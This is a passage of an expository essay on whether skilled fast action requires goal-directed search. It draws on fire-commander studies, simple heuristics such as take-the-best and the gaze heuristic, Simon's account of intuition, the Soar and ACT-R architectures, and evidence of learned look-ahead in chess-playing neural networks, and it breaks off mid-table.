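However, Hutchins and colleagues counted only 20 of the 80 actions as meant to settle the incident. Officers took another 24 to get into a better tactical position, 22 to manage their resources and 14 to gain information. Someone who radios an aircraft to see how it responds gives up little, and so has less reason to compare alternatives than someone deciding whether to fire. This may partly explain why the officers rarely compared options.

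The naval research followed an incident in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's commander believed was a threat, killing everyone on board. Five people in the ship's combat centre had reported that the aircraft was descending, but the ship's data tapes later showed that it had been climbing. Hutchins and colleagues blame the error partly on displays that showed no record of past altitude. An officer who acts by recognition responds to the situation as he or she understands it, so a mistaken understanding will probably bring the wrong action to mind.

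Other studies found that people rarely compared options. Klein reports that the model accounted for 50 to 95 per cent of experienced people's decisions in research on tank platoon leaders, design engineers, military planners and two kinds of firefighter. The engineers were under little time pressure, so if they also rarely compared options, time pressure can't be the whole explanation.

These figures describe what people do but give little evidence of whether it works. An experiment by Driskell, Salas and Hall (1994), which Klein summarises, comes closer to testing this. Some experienced naval officers learned to scan all the relevant information systematically and review it before deciding. They performed worse than officers who were free to look at only what they needed, in any order. This supports letting experts gather information selectively, but the experiment did not vary whether officers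 compared options.

### From no comparison to no means-ends search

The strongest conclusion people draw from this research is that skilled action under pressure does not require weighing means against ends. Klein comes close to saying this in the Air Force report, where he lists several common beliefs about decision making that he considers mistaken. One is that the way to solve a problem is to define the goal and then look for ways to reduce the difference between the present state and the desired one. The General Problem Solver follows almost exactly this procedure.

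Klein objects that most practical goals are ill-defined, so a person who had to define the goal first could never begin. People instead look for solutions and refine the goal at the same time, and a failed attempt often shows them what they need. He also argues that people recognise promising starting points and build a solution from there, and that they don't usually search through a space of possible paths the way many AI programs do.

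If this is right, it weakens Barnett and Gillen's argument that a successful agent must work out new strategies on the spot because it can't have memorised one for every obstacle. A prototype covers a whole class of fires, so a commander may need far fewer prototypes than there are possible fires. Most incidents in the 1985 study were chosen because they were difficult or unusual, yet commanders drew their action from stored knowledge at four in five decision points. But Klein and colleagues note that many of the decisions were routine. An unusual fire can consist largely of ordinary decisions, which a commander can handle by recognition without recognising anything new.

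The data also don't fully support the conclusion, because the coders recorded whether an officer compared options but had no category for setting a subgoal. An officer who considered a single option, like the commander who lifted the driver out of the crashed car, might have reached it through a means-ends step or recalled it from memory, and the counts can't distinguish between the two.

The 11 constructed options, 7 per cent of the total, are even harder to reconcile with the strong conclusion. Klein and colleagues say that in these cases the officer has recognised what kind of action is needed but still has to find a way to carry it out. When the usual method is unavailable, looking for another is very close to setting a subgoal. These cases also include some of the most inventive decisions in the study. The interviews are therefore much stronger evidence for serial evaluation than for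 the absence of means-ends search.

### Limits of the 1985 study

The study relies on the officers' memories. Of the 32 incidents, 19 had happened within the previous year, but 11 were more than three years old. Klein and colleagues argue that people remember unusual events at work better than routine ones. They also say they asked officers to recreate what they had seen, heard and thought at particular moments, rather than to give reasons, and that officers firmly rejected suggestions that they had considered other options. These rejections make it less likely that the officers were just trying to please the interviewers. But an officer might not remember a comparison that took two seconds, and could then sincerely deny having made it.

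The decision points are also partly the researchers' own construction. The team often had to infer that an alternative existed, which affects the headline figure for how often officers compared options. According to the report's discussion, officers identified more than one option at only 28 of the 156 points and compared options at 16 (the tables give 18). Those 16 are about 10 per cent of all decision points, but 57 per cent of the points where the officer had more than one option in mind. Officers rarely thought of a second option, but the higher percentage suggests that they often compared options when they did.

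The team also did not formally check whether different coders would classify the same decision the same way. Coding took three to seven hours per incident, and they judged a formal check impractical with so many incidents. Instead, a second member of the project read each analysis, and the two lead investigators then read it again. This would catch careless mistakes, but all the readers belonged to the team developing the model. Coders had to judge whether a decision was a prototype match or a constructed option, and outsiders might have judged differently.

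Finally, nobody scored the decisions, and some were clearly poor. At a restaurant fire, a commander went down to a lower basement alone to look for the flames, then lost valuable time running back up several flights of stairs to fetch the hose crew. Klein explains that researchers in the wider field treat experts' strategies as the standard when a task has no agreed right answer. This is reasonable for training novices, but it can't show that the experts would have done worse by comparing options.

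In the foreword to the 1988 report, the Army Research Institute's technical director wrote that the firefighters had provided a test of the model and that the basic approach had been validated. Klein and colleagues were more cautious in the report itself, writing that they did not present the data "as firm evidence supporting our model" and that the interviews had enabled them to generate new hypotheses.

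Later researchers have relied less on memory. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey studied commanders in the UK Fire and Rescue Service using video filmed from the commanders' point of view. They had the footage coded independently and used it to help the commanders recall what they had been thinking. They too found that decisions departed markedly from the textbook models behind the service's official guidance. This makes it less likely that faulty memory alone explains the 1985 result, although a departure from the textbook is not in itself evidence that the commanders acted by recognition.

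## The case from simple rules that fit their environment

Fire commanders build up their prototypes over many years. Another research programme argues that people can often do well with much less knowledge by using heuristics, which are simple rules for judging or acting that use only part of the available information. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer leads the programme, and he and Peter Todd worked on it together for many years at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin.

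Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, describe a doctor who must decide whether a heart attack patient is at high risk. The doctor could take all the usual measurements and combine them in a statistical formula, or ask at most three questions. If the patient's systolic blood pressure has fallen below 91, the risk is high. If it hasn't and the patient is under 62.5 years old, the risk is low. For an older patient, the risk is high only if the heart is beating too fast. The statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues designed these questions, which classified patients more accurately than some much more complex methods.

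Todd and Gigerenzer think a heuristic is good or bad only relative to the environment in which someone uses it, a view they call ecological rationality. They don't conclude that simple rules are always better.

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) start from the same fact as Barnett and Gillen, that nobody can list every possibility in advance. But to calculate the best response to a new obstacle on the spot, an agent needs to know the options, their consequences and how likely these are. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that an agent with only a few observations may do better with a rule that ignores most of this information.

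### Bias and variance

People usually defend heuristics as a way to save effort at some cost in accuracy. Gigerenzer and Brighton make the stronger claim that a heuristic can be more accurate even if information and computation are free. They explain this with a standard result from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose someone learns to predict something from a small sample, and we could repeat this with many different samples. Bias is how far the average prediction is from the truth. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the error that nobody could predict.

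Suppose a restaurant averages 52 guests on Mondays, with a standard deviation of 12. One manager always prepares for 50. This prediction has a squared bias of (52 − 50)² = 4 and zero variance, because it never changes. Another manager uses the average of the last four Mondays, which has no bias but a variance of 12² ÷ 4 = 36. The noise is 12² = 144 for both, so the expected squared error is 148 for the first manager and 180 for the second.

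The second manager would do as well as the first by averaging 36 Mondays, and better by averaging more. The second manager would also do better if the true average were 70, because the first manager's squared bias would then be 400. The fixed guess is therefore better only if there are few records and the guess is close to the truth.

Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect by fitting curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More flexible curves fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the temperatures on other days. They then made up temperatures that followed a cubic curve plus noise. A quadratic predicted these better than a tenth-degree polynomial did, even though only the latter can match a cubic.

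An investor dividing money among ten funds faces a similar problem. The method that won Harry Markowitz a Nobel prize requires estimates of ten average returns, ten variances and 45 covariances, whereas dividing the money equally requires none. Markowitz used equal division for his own retirement savings. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared it with 14 more complex methods on seven investment problems, giving those methods ten years of data. Equal division came first on one measure of risk-adjusted returns and fifth on another.

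### Catching a ball

The programme's best-known example is a baseball outfielder running to catch a fly ball. Gigerenzer and Brighton say experiments show that players use simple rules to do this. One is the gaze heuristic, in which the player watches the ball and runs so that its image moves in a particular way. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that such a player behaves "as if he had solved a set of differential equations", but Gigerenzer and Brighton say there is no evidence that brains solve them.

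The version that works from the start of the flight goes back to a 1968 article by Seville Chapman (not the Chapman who wrote Blockhead). Suppose that the batter hits the ball straight towards the fielder and that there is no air resistance. Let *v* be the ball's horizontal speed, *T* the length of its flight and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. After *t* seconds:

- The ball's height is *gt*(*T* − *t*)/2, which is zero when the batter hits it and again when it lands.
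- Its horizontal distance from the landing point is *v*(*T* − *t*).

A fielder standing at the landing point sees the ball at an angle of elevation α, whose tangent is the height divided by the distance. The factor (*T* − *t*) cancels, which leaves

tan α = *gt*/(2*v*)

The tangent therefore grows at a constant rate. If *v* is 15 metres per second, the rate is 9.8 ÷ 30, or about 0.33 per second. Anywhere else, the rate changes. Suppose that the ball stays in the air for three seconds and so lands 45 metres away:

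| Where the fielder stands | Rise in tan α, first second | Rise in tan α, next second |
|---|---|---|
| 45 metres away, at the landing point | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 55 metres away, too far back | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 35 metres away, too close | 0.49 | 1.47 |

If the ball's rise in the fielder's view slows, the fielder should run forward. If it speeds up, the ball will pass overhead and the fielder should run back.

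A fielder who runs so that tan α grows at a constant rate *k* will reach the place where the ball lands. Because tan α = *kt*, the fielder's horizontal distance from the ball is the ball's height divided by *kt*, which is *g*(*T* − *t*)/(2*k*). This distance shrinks steadily and reaches zero when the ball lands. For the fielder who starts 55 metres away, the tangent at first grows at 0.27 per second. To keep it growing at that rate, the fielder must run forward at 3.3 metres per second, which covers the ten metres in three seconds. The fielder doesn't need to know any of these numbers, or where the ball will land.

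*Paradoxical popups* (2008), a paper on why some high balls are hard to catch, notes that Chapman wrongly thought the effects of air resistance and spin were negligible. The constant running speed depends on this assumption, but the main argument doesn't. On any path, the horizontal distance to the ball equals its height divided by tan α. If tan α isn't zero when the height reaches zero, the distance must be zero too. The rule therefore works in wind and with spin if the fielder can see the ball and run fast enough to follow the rule.

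The same argument applies to a simpler version, in which the fielder keeps the angle itself constant. This works only when the ball is already high, because a fielder who tried it while the ball was still rising would have to keep backing away. Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that the two versions share their first two steps, fixing one's gaze on the ball and starting to run, and differ only in the third, how to adjust one's speed. They suggest that people often deal with new tasks by changing one part of a rule they already have.

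A fielder using the gaze heuristic can overcome many obstacles without any look-ahead, and so wants to catch the ball in the behaviourist sense. But the goal is part of the rule. Fielders are sometimes better off letting a foul ball drop, because a runner on third base may score after a catch. The gaze heuristic can't produce this behaviour. It also can't take the fielder to a spot five metres behind the landing point, because it never identifies that point. A fielder who wants to do either needs a different rule, and something other than the gaze heuristic has to select it.

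### A planner that follows the same path

A fielder who does predict and plan might run in the same way. Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, simulated a catcher with an explicit goal. Its cost function penalises the distance between catcher and ball at the end of the flight, uncertainty about the state of the play, and the catcher's energy use. At each moment the catcher plans its movements for the rest of the flight, makes the first one, then looks again and replans.

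Belousov and colleagues first simulated an earlier experiment with human catchers, in which the ball flew 15 metres in three seconds and the catcher started about six metres from where it would land. The simulated catcher's path fitted all four of the main catching heuristics about as closely as the human paths had. In particular, tan α grew at a constant rate, although nobody had programmed the catcher to keep that rate constant.

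Belousov and colleagues' result weakens the evidence for the gaze heuristic. If a planner and someone following the rule take nearly the same path, researchers can't tell from an ordinary catch which they are watching. The result doesn't show that human catchers plan. Belousov and colleagues call it a "computational level explanation", which means it describes the problem the behaviour solves and leaves open how the brain solves it. A goal-change test might distinguish planning from rule-following. If we changed the cost function so that the simulated catcher should end up five metres behind the ball, it would run there without learning a new rule.

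Longer hits can also distinguish them. Belousov and colleagues simulated balls that would land too far behind the catcher to reach by running backwards. The simulated catcher turned away, sprinted and then turned round to find the ball, and none of the four heuristics described its path. Real players do this too. In 1985 Brancazio wrote that the best outfielders can turn their backs on the ball, run to the landing point and wait there. A fielder who isn't looking at the ball can't adjust to its image, so these players must have some estimate of where it will land.

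The simulations also suggest when prediction is worthwhile. A simulated catcher with slow reactions but reliable predictions of the ball's flight ran straight to the predicted landing point, whereas one with unreliable predictions kept turning back to look. This fits Gigerenzer and Brighton's point that a calculation is only as good as the estimates behind it, but it also implies that a good catcher needs to be able to predict the ball's flight as well as watch it.

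### Comparing two cities

The gaze heuristic controls movement. Take-the-best, another of the programme's main examples, is a rule for judging which of two things is greater. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested it on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, using nine yes/no cues to a city's size. Each cue has a validity. For example, among all pairs of cities in which only one has a football team in the top league, the one with the team is larger 87 per cent of the time. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person does the following:

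1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess.
2. If you recognise both, look up the most valid cue.
3. If the cue favours one city, choose that city and ignore all the other cues.
4. If it doesn't, go on to the next most valid cue. If no cues are left, guess.

Take Hamburg and Cologne, and suppose that the person knows the facts that Gigerenzer and Goldstein list for both:

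| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | No | No |
| Has hosted an exposition | 91% | Yes | Yes |
| Top-league football team | 87% | Yes | Yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 78% | Yes | Yes |
| State capital | 77% | Yes | No |

The first four cues don't distinguish between the cities. The fifth favours Hamburg, so the person stops there and chooses it. This is correct, since Hamburg had about 1.65 million inhabitants and Cologne about 950,000. The sixth cue, whether the city has a one-letter code on its licence plates, would have favoured Cologne. Someone who counted the features would have found five for each city and had to guess.

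The rule can also go wrong. Nuremberg and Leipzig match on the first two cues, but only Nuremberg had a top-league team. The person therefore chooses Nuremberg, although Leipzig was slightly larger.

Gigerenzer's group went on to compare take-the-best with other methods in 20 environments, including one where the task was to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. The main rival was multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every cue a weight and adds them up. To test prediction, the researchers set each method up on half of the data and tried it on the other half. Todd and Gigerenzer report these averages:

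| Method | Cues used | Correct when fitting known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Counting cues for and against | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Cues in random order, stopping at the first that decides | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate method on the cases it had already seen, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new ones, while that of take-the-best fell by only four. Regression estimates how the cues depend on each other, and with little data these estimates vary a lot from sample to sample. Take-the-best does not estimate these dependencies, which adds some bias in many environments but reduces the variance. It beat regression by only three points on new cases, so it is more impressive that it did so well with less than a third of the cues.

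More powerful methods don't reliably beat take-the-best either. Chater and colleagues compared it with a neural network and several other learning methods on the city task. Take-the-best matched or beat them when it learned from up to 40 per cent of the cities, but fell behind with more. Brighton later pointed out that their test included cities from the training sample, which favours methods that memorise. When he tested only on new cities, take-the-best did better than the others at every sample size.

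But take-the-best doesn't outperform other rules in every environment. It does well if the cues largely repeat each other, or if each cue matters at least as much as all the later ones combined, as with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, though the second condition doesn't guarantee that it does best. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment that met this condition, with cues that were unrelated to each other. Take-the-best had no bias there, but it performed worse than a version of the rule that takes account of dependencies between cues, because take-the-best had higher variance.

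In take-the-best, the order of the cues reflects the goal. The football cue comes before the licence-plate cue because it is a better guide to population. Someone who wanted to know which city has cheaper housing would need a different order, and perhaps different cues. People seem to notice when a question calls for a different rule. Pohl asked people about Swiss cities and found that 89 per cent relied on whether they recognised a city's name to judge its population, but only 54 per cent did so to judge its distance from the town of Interlaken. Famous cities tend to be larger but aren't reliably closer to Interlaken. Whether people used the recognition rule therefore depended on what they were trying to find out, which the rule itself doesn't represent.

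### New cases and new environments

The figures for new cases concern only the mildest kind of unfamiliarity. Both halves of the data came from the same environment, so the new cases were instances of a known kind. The formula for bias and variance also depends on new observations following the same underlying pattern as the old ones. If the restaurant's street closes for repairs, the manager who prepares for 50 guests and the manager who averages past Mondays may both be badly wrong.

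Todd and Gigerenzer argue that simple rules should still work after some change in the environment, because the most important cues tend to stay important. For example, April brings showers to northern places year after year, while May flowers depend on many things that vary. Their argument is plausible for small changes, but the comparison of the 20 environments doesn't test it.

Leipzig shows how a good cue can become misleading. It had been in East Germany, and Dresden was the only former East German city in the data with a team in the top league. In a comparison between any of the others and a western city with a team, the football cue favours the western city, whatever their sizes. Someone who had learned the cue from western cities could not tell this from the cue itself.

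The gaze heuristic works better in unfamiliar situations. A fielder may never have met a particular combination of wind, spin and speed, but the geometry is the same for every combination. This is strong evidence that a simple rule can handle new combinations of known parts, much as Blockhead could handle new arrangements of blocks.

Neither example shows that simple rules work when nobody can list the possibilities. In the city task, the researchers supplied the two options and the nine cues. In Barnett and Gillen's hard tasks, much of the difficulty lies in finding an option at all. In Ginsberg's example of the baby who keeps moving the blocks, take-the-best might help someone choose between carrying both blocks and locking the baby in the bathroom, but it wouldn't produce either option.

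### Choosing a rule

If every rule suits only some environments, people need a way to choose among rules. Todd and Gigerenzer raise the concern that a person might need a separate heuristic for every slightly different environment. They reply that simple rules leave out so much detail that each one applies to many environments. This reduces the number of rules needed but doesn't explain how a person picks one.

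Gigerenzer and Brighton describe three things that guide the choice of heuristic. The first is memory. Someone who has heard of the tennis player Andy Roddick but not of Tommy Robredo can pick the familiar name, while someone who knows a lot about both players can't use that rule and may use take-the-best instead. The second is feedback. Rieskamp and Otto proposed that people learn which heuristics to use the same way they learn which actions to take, by repeating what has worked. The third is the structure of the environment, which people seem to respond to, as in the study of Swiss cities.

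Learning from feedback is slow if the environment changes. In a simplified version of such a model, a person starts with a score of 10 for each of two rules, adds a point to a rule's score whenever it succeeds, and picks rules in proportion to their scores. After 30 successes with rule A and 10 with rule B, the scores are 40 and 20, so the person picks A two-thirds of the time. If A then stops working and B always works, the person needs about 48 more decisions, on average, to become as likely to pick B as A. A commander at a new kind of fire can't make that many attempts. This choice of rule is a kind of cached response, and it lags behind the situation as other cached responses do.

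Gigerenzer and Brighton also suggest a rule for new tasks, when a person doesn't yet know which cues are best. The person looks up cues in any order and stops when two of them favour the same option. Karelaia showed that this works well when people know little about the cues' validity and the cues are easy to look up. In experiments, many people use the rule while a problem is new. But the person still has to know which facts count as cues and which option each one favours, and in a new kind of situation they may not.

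In *Imagining and building wise machines*, a paper on human wisdom and its lessons for AI, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) propose that people choose between heuristics using metacognition, or thinking about their own thinking. They point out that heuristics often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost", and can fail when conditions change. A wise person therefore looks for missing information, decides which strategy suits the case, and checks whether the result makes sense. One of their examples is an eminent cardiologist who asks a junior colleague for advice after realising that the colleague knows more about a patient's history.

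Metacognition is a more promising answer for new kinds of situation, because a person can notice that a rule is giving absurd results without having seen it fail before. But Johnson and colleagues say more about what metacognition has to achieve than about how it works. A person needs some standard to judge whether a result makes sense. If that standard represents the outcome the person wants, the account reintroduces a represented goal when the person chooses a rule.

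### Two ideas of intuition

Gigerenzer and Klein both think intuition is valuable, but they mean different things by it. Klein (2015), in *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, describes Gigerenzer's heuristics as general-purpose tools that even novices can use. For Klein, intuition comes from a large store of specific patterns built up through experience. The two accounts can still predict the same behaviour. For example, Gigerenzer's school studies take-the-first, a rule of acting on the first option that comes to mind, which is close to what Klein found among fire commanders.

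Klein discusses a study in which Garcia-Retamero and Dhami asked experienced burglars, experienced police officers and novices to judge which homes a burglar would choose. Take-the-best described the judgments of both expert groups, while the novices weighed and added the cues. But the burglars relied mainly on whether the home had an alarm, and the police on whether it had ground-floor doors and windows that gave easy access. Klein would have liked to know how they made these judgments. Access may depend on whether bushes hide a window, or whether the particular burglar is tall enough to reach an open one upstairs.

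The study also complicates the idea that heuristics are tools for novices, since the experts used the simple rule. A rule that stops at the first useful cue works best for someone who already knows which cue to check first, and the burglars and the police had probably learned from their work to check different ones. An expert in a new kind of situation may therefore have the same difficulty on either account, because Klein's expert has no pattern that fits and Gigerenzer's has a rule but doesn't know which cue to check first.

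## The case that the search has been moved, not removed

A commander who gives an order within seconds, or a fielder who follows a rule about angles, may rely on search even though neither seems to. Someone may have done the searching earlier, or it may be happening in a way that is hard to notice. On this view, fast recognition is the stored result of search done at another time or place.

The view owes much to Herbert Simon's account of intuition. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, Simon (1992) imagines an expert cook who tells a friend how long a dish should stay in the oven, but says she has no systematic rules and just uses her intuition. Simon holds that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his explanation, the friend's question acts as a cue that gives the cook access to information in her memory, and that information supplies the answer.

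The cook can't describe how she reached the answer, just as people can't say which features let them recognise a friend. So an expert's sincere report that no search took place is weak evidence about how the right answer got into the expert's memory.

Simon models such knowledge as productions, rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". When a doctor notices certain symptoms, one production brings to mind a diagnosis, or a test that would settle it. Another production links the diagnosis to a treatment. Simon adds that experts can also reason and search, but he puts recognition at the core of their skill.

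### How practice stores a solution

Soar, a computer model of human thought that Allen Newell helped to develop, shows how search could turn into recognition. When the program can't select its next step, it reaches an impasse, sets a subgoal and reasons until it has a result. A process called chunking then turns this reasoning into a new rule. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains that the new rule bypasses both the impasse and the reasoning that would have followed it. *Memory As A Monadic Control Construct In Problem-Solving* describes chunking as "permanent goal-based caching".

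For the parent whose car won't start on the way to nursery school, chunking would turn the whole chain of subgoals into a single rule: if you need the car and the battery is dead, phone the shop. The next time, the parent would phone at once and might honestly say there was nothing to work out.

The other model, ACT-R, comes from John Anderson's work on how people acquire skills. Its version of this process, knowledge compilation, merges two rules that fire one after the other. The merged rule can also include a fact that the program previously had to retrieve from memory. If one rule recalls the shop's number and the next dials it, the merged rule dials the number directly. If each round of practice merged neighbouring pairs, a chain of eight rules would take three rounds to become one.

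Soar can compress a whole stretch of reasoning into a single rule and use it immediately, while ACT-R must learn a rule several times before using it. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* reports that researchers who wanted Soar to match human learning closely had to add the same requirement. Both models show that practice could produce fast responses by compressing reasoning into rules, but they don't show that a fire commander's responses developed this way.

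A compiled rule may still depend on a goal. *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017) describes a goal module that tracks the current subgoal, and Simon notes that a production can include a goal symbol among its conditions, so the rule fires only when that goal is active. But the symbol only selects among stored rules. It doesn't help the program work out where an action would lead, so it is no use for a goal that has no stored rules. In that case Soar reaches an impasse and starts searching again.

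### Five places for the search

The most obvious possibility is that the search happened earlier, during learning. The commuter who memorised the turns searched when first finding the route. A cached response therefore needs no represented goal at the moment of acting, although it may need a goal symbol to trigger it.

Experts can also put much of their effort into working out what the situation is. Once the neurologist had recognised the banker's nerve disorder, the choice of drug followed. A naval officer who builds a story to explain an aircraft's odd course is searching among explanations rather than actions. Testing each story against the evidence doesn't require a represented outcome, though a goal may still influence what the officer looks for.

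Mental simulation requires a represented goal. The commander who imagined lifting the driver out through the roof of the car had to tell a good outcome from a bad one. His goal could be as rough as getting the driver out without further injury, but he needed it while he was deciding.

People can also search by acting and correcting. Simon's example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Some people plan their moves in their heads, while others look at the disks, work out only the next move, and make it, so that the positions of the disks show their progress. Whether this kind of search needs a represented goal depends on what the person corrects towards. A player who compares the disks with the finished stack represents the outcome, but a fielder can catch a ball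 without doing so, by running in a way that keeps the ball's image rising steadily.

Finally, other people may have done the search. Simon points out that people learn their strategies and knowledge largely from those around them. A recipe records the results of someone else's trials, and a person can follow it exactly without knowing what the dish will be. The recipe's writer had the goal in mind. The fire commanders may also have learned many of their prototypes from other people, but the 1985 study found no case in which someone else supplied the options during an incident.

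### Twenty-five rooms and one exit

The goal-change test can distinguish a cached response from a represented goal. For example, two robots might have to reach the exit of a building from any room. The building has 25 rooms in a five-by-five grid, with a door between every two neighbouring rooms, and the exit is in the north-east corner room.

One robot has a table with 24 cached responses, one for each room without the exit. For the 20 rooms in the four western columns, the response is "go east". For the other four, it is "go north". Following the table always takes the robot to the exit by a shortest route.

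The other robot has a map of the rooms and their 40 doors, plus one more item, the location of the exit. It finds its way as follows:

1. Mark the exit room 0.
2. Mark that room's neighbours 1, their unmarked neighbours 2, and so on until every room has a number.
3. From the present room, keep moving to a neighbour with a lower number.

Suppose the exit moves to the north-west corner, and someone tells both robots. The robot with the map changes one item, renumbers the rooms and sets off in the right direction. The robot with the table still heads for the north-east corner. Of its 24 responses, only the four that say "go north" still follow a shortest route. Nineteen are wrong, and the other one is for the new exit room, where the robot no longer needs to move. The table also has no response for the old exit room.

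The robot with the table might learn from experience, but slowly. Suppose it corrects a room's response only after moving from that room into one it already knows leads to the exit. Its first successful trip then corrects only the response for the last room before the exit. The farthest room with a wrong response is seven doors away, so the robot needs at least seven successful trips to correct the whole table.

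The test has to use a goal the agent hasn't practised. A robot with 25 tables, one for each possible exit, would hold 600 responses and could switch immediately to any single exit. But if the building had two exits and the robot had to use the nearer, its tables wouldn't show which one that was. The robot with the map could mark both exits 0. The building must also stay the same, because a robot that fails after someone locks a door may fail only because its map is outdated.

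Someone who fails to act on a goal may still represent it. A person who has just moved house, for example, may know the new address and still drive to the old one. They represent the new goal, but it isn't controlling their driving. The same distinction matters for experiments that test whether human experts and trained animals adjust at once when a goal changes.

### An engine's search stored in a network

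Chess networks are the clearest case of moved search, because we know what did the searching and how long it took. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues first circulated *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) under the title "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search". They took ten million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16, an engine that searches through moves and replies, spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken one engine about 24 years.

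Ruoss and colleagues then trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to predict these estimates from the position and the move. To play, the program scores every legal move with the network and picks the one with the highest score. It never generates the opponent's replies. Unlike most of the fire commanders, however, it compares all its options, about 30 in a typical position.

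The largest network, with 270 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8 per cent for Stockfish. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network can't have solved the rest from memory. Stockfish's search of about 530 million positions produced the training data, but nearly every new game goes beyond those positions, so the network must also have learned regularities in chess that hold in others.

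The network was still weaker than its teacher, Stockfish. Its Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, was 2299 in games against other programs on Lichess, compared with 2713 for Stockfish at 50 milliseconds a move. Under the usual formula, Stockfish would score about 92 per cent against the network. The network has been called a grandmaster because of its better-known rating of 2895, which came from fast games against people.

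In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think there isn't enough evidence to call chess networks that play without search "grandmasters", and they prefer "master". Ratings depend heavily on the opponents, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. They think the strongest such network is one from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess project. It learned to match how often a search program examined each move, which is a useful guide because such programs spend more time on promising moves.

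Miłosz and colleagues then trained this network further by having it play against itself without search. Its score on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent. The gains came from puzzles where the original network had ranked the right move second or third. The extra training recovered no solution to which the original network had given a probability below about 5 per cent. The network's gains from self-play therefore depended on what it had already learned from the earlier search.

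A version of the network trained only on puzzles made the largest gains at finding winning combinations but lost roughly 260 rating points in actual games. If the network chose every move by calculating what would win, getting better at finding wins shouldn't have made it play worse. This suggests that its skill consists at least partly of habits that training can strengthen or weaken independently.

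### Look-ahead inside the fast response

A network that gives its answer in a single pass may still look ahead during that pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in an earlier Leela network with 15 layers. They chose 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network didn't. The network does a separate set of calculations for each square of the board at each layer, which allowed the following experiment:

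1. Make a copy of the puzzle with one small change that greatly affects the network's choice of move but hardly affects the weaker network's.
2. Run the network on both versions.
3. Run it on the original again, but replace the values for one square at one layer with those from the altered version.
4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

The network's choice of the player's first move depends partly on the square the player will move to on the third move (the opponent makes the second). When Jenner and colleagues replaced the values for that square in layer 10, the effect was equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. In log odds, this was more than three times the largest effect from any unrelated square. If the network judged only the present position, the third move's square should have no special importance. Jenner and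 colleagues could also read the third move from the network's internal values with 92 per cent accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh. The network also processed alternative lines of play, and how it looked ahead depended heavily on the type of position.

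Later work on a newer Leela network suggests that it compares moves in parallel. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, identified the 100 internal features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two sets overlapped by only 7 per cent. In one position, the network gave a pawn capture a probability of 36 per cent and an immediate checkmate 29 per cent. When the researchers removed one of the player's own pawns, which seemed unrelated to the checkmate, the checkmate's probability rose to 92 per cent.

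This kind of hidden search also occurs outside chess. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a program that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Nobody had built a planner into the program, but it seemed to form and evaluate plans internally, even on levels with more boxes and targets than those in its training.

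These results suggest that a fast response isn't always a cached one. Training stored the results of an earlier search in the chess network, but it also seems to have given the network a limited ability to search. If the same can happen in people, speed and a lack of conscious deliberation are poor evidence that an expert isn't looking ahead.

Look-ahead does not always decide the move, though. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of the Leela network favoured the right move but the final output was different. The signs of look-ahead were still there. The right move was usually a forcing one, such as a check or a capture, and in 68 per cent of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move.

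To test whether a learned preference for safety was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's internal values so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Without retraining, it then solved 72 per cent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. The preference therefore helped in some positions and hurt in others, as a habit would.

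### Unfamiliar boards and a different objective

If a network's skill is stored search, it should fade as positions become less like those in training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's best move. They removed from the training data every position with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three queens, and every position with two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on positions like these and on others that were stranger still:

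| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top three |
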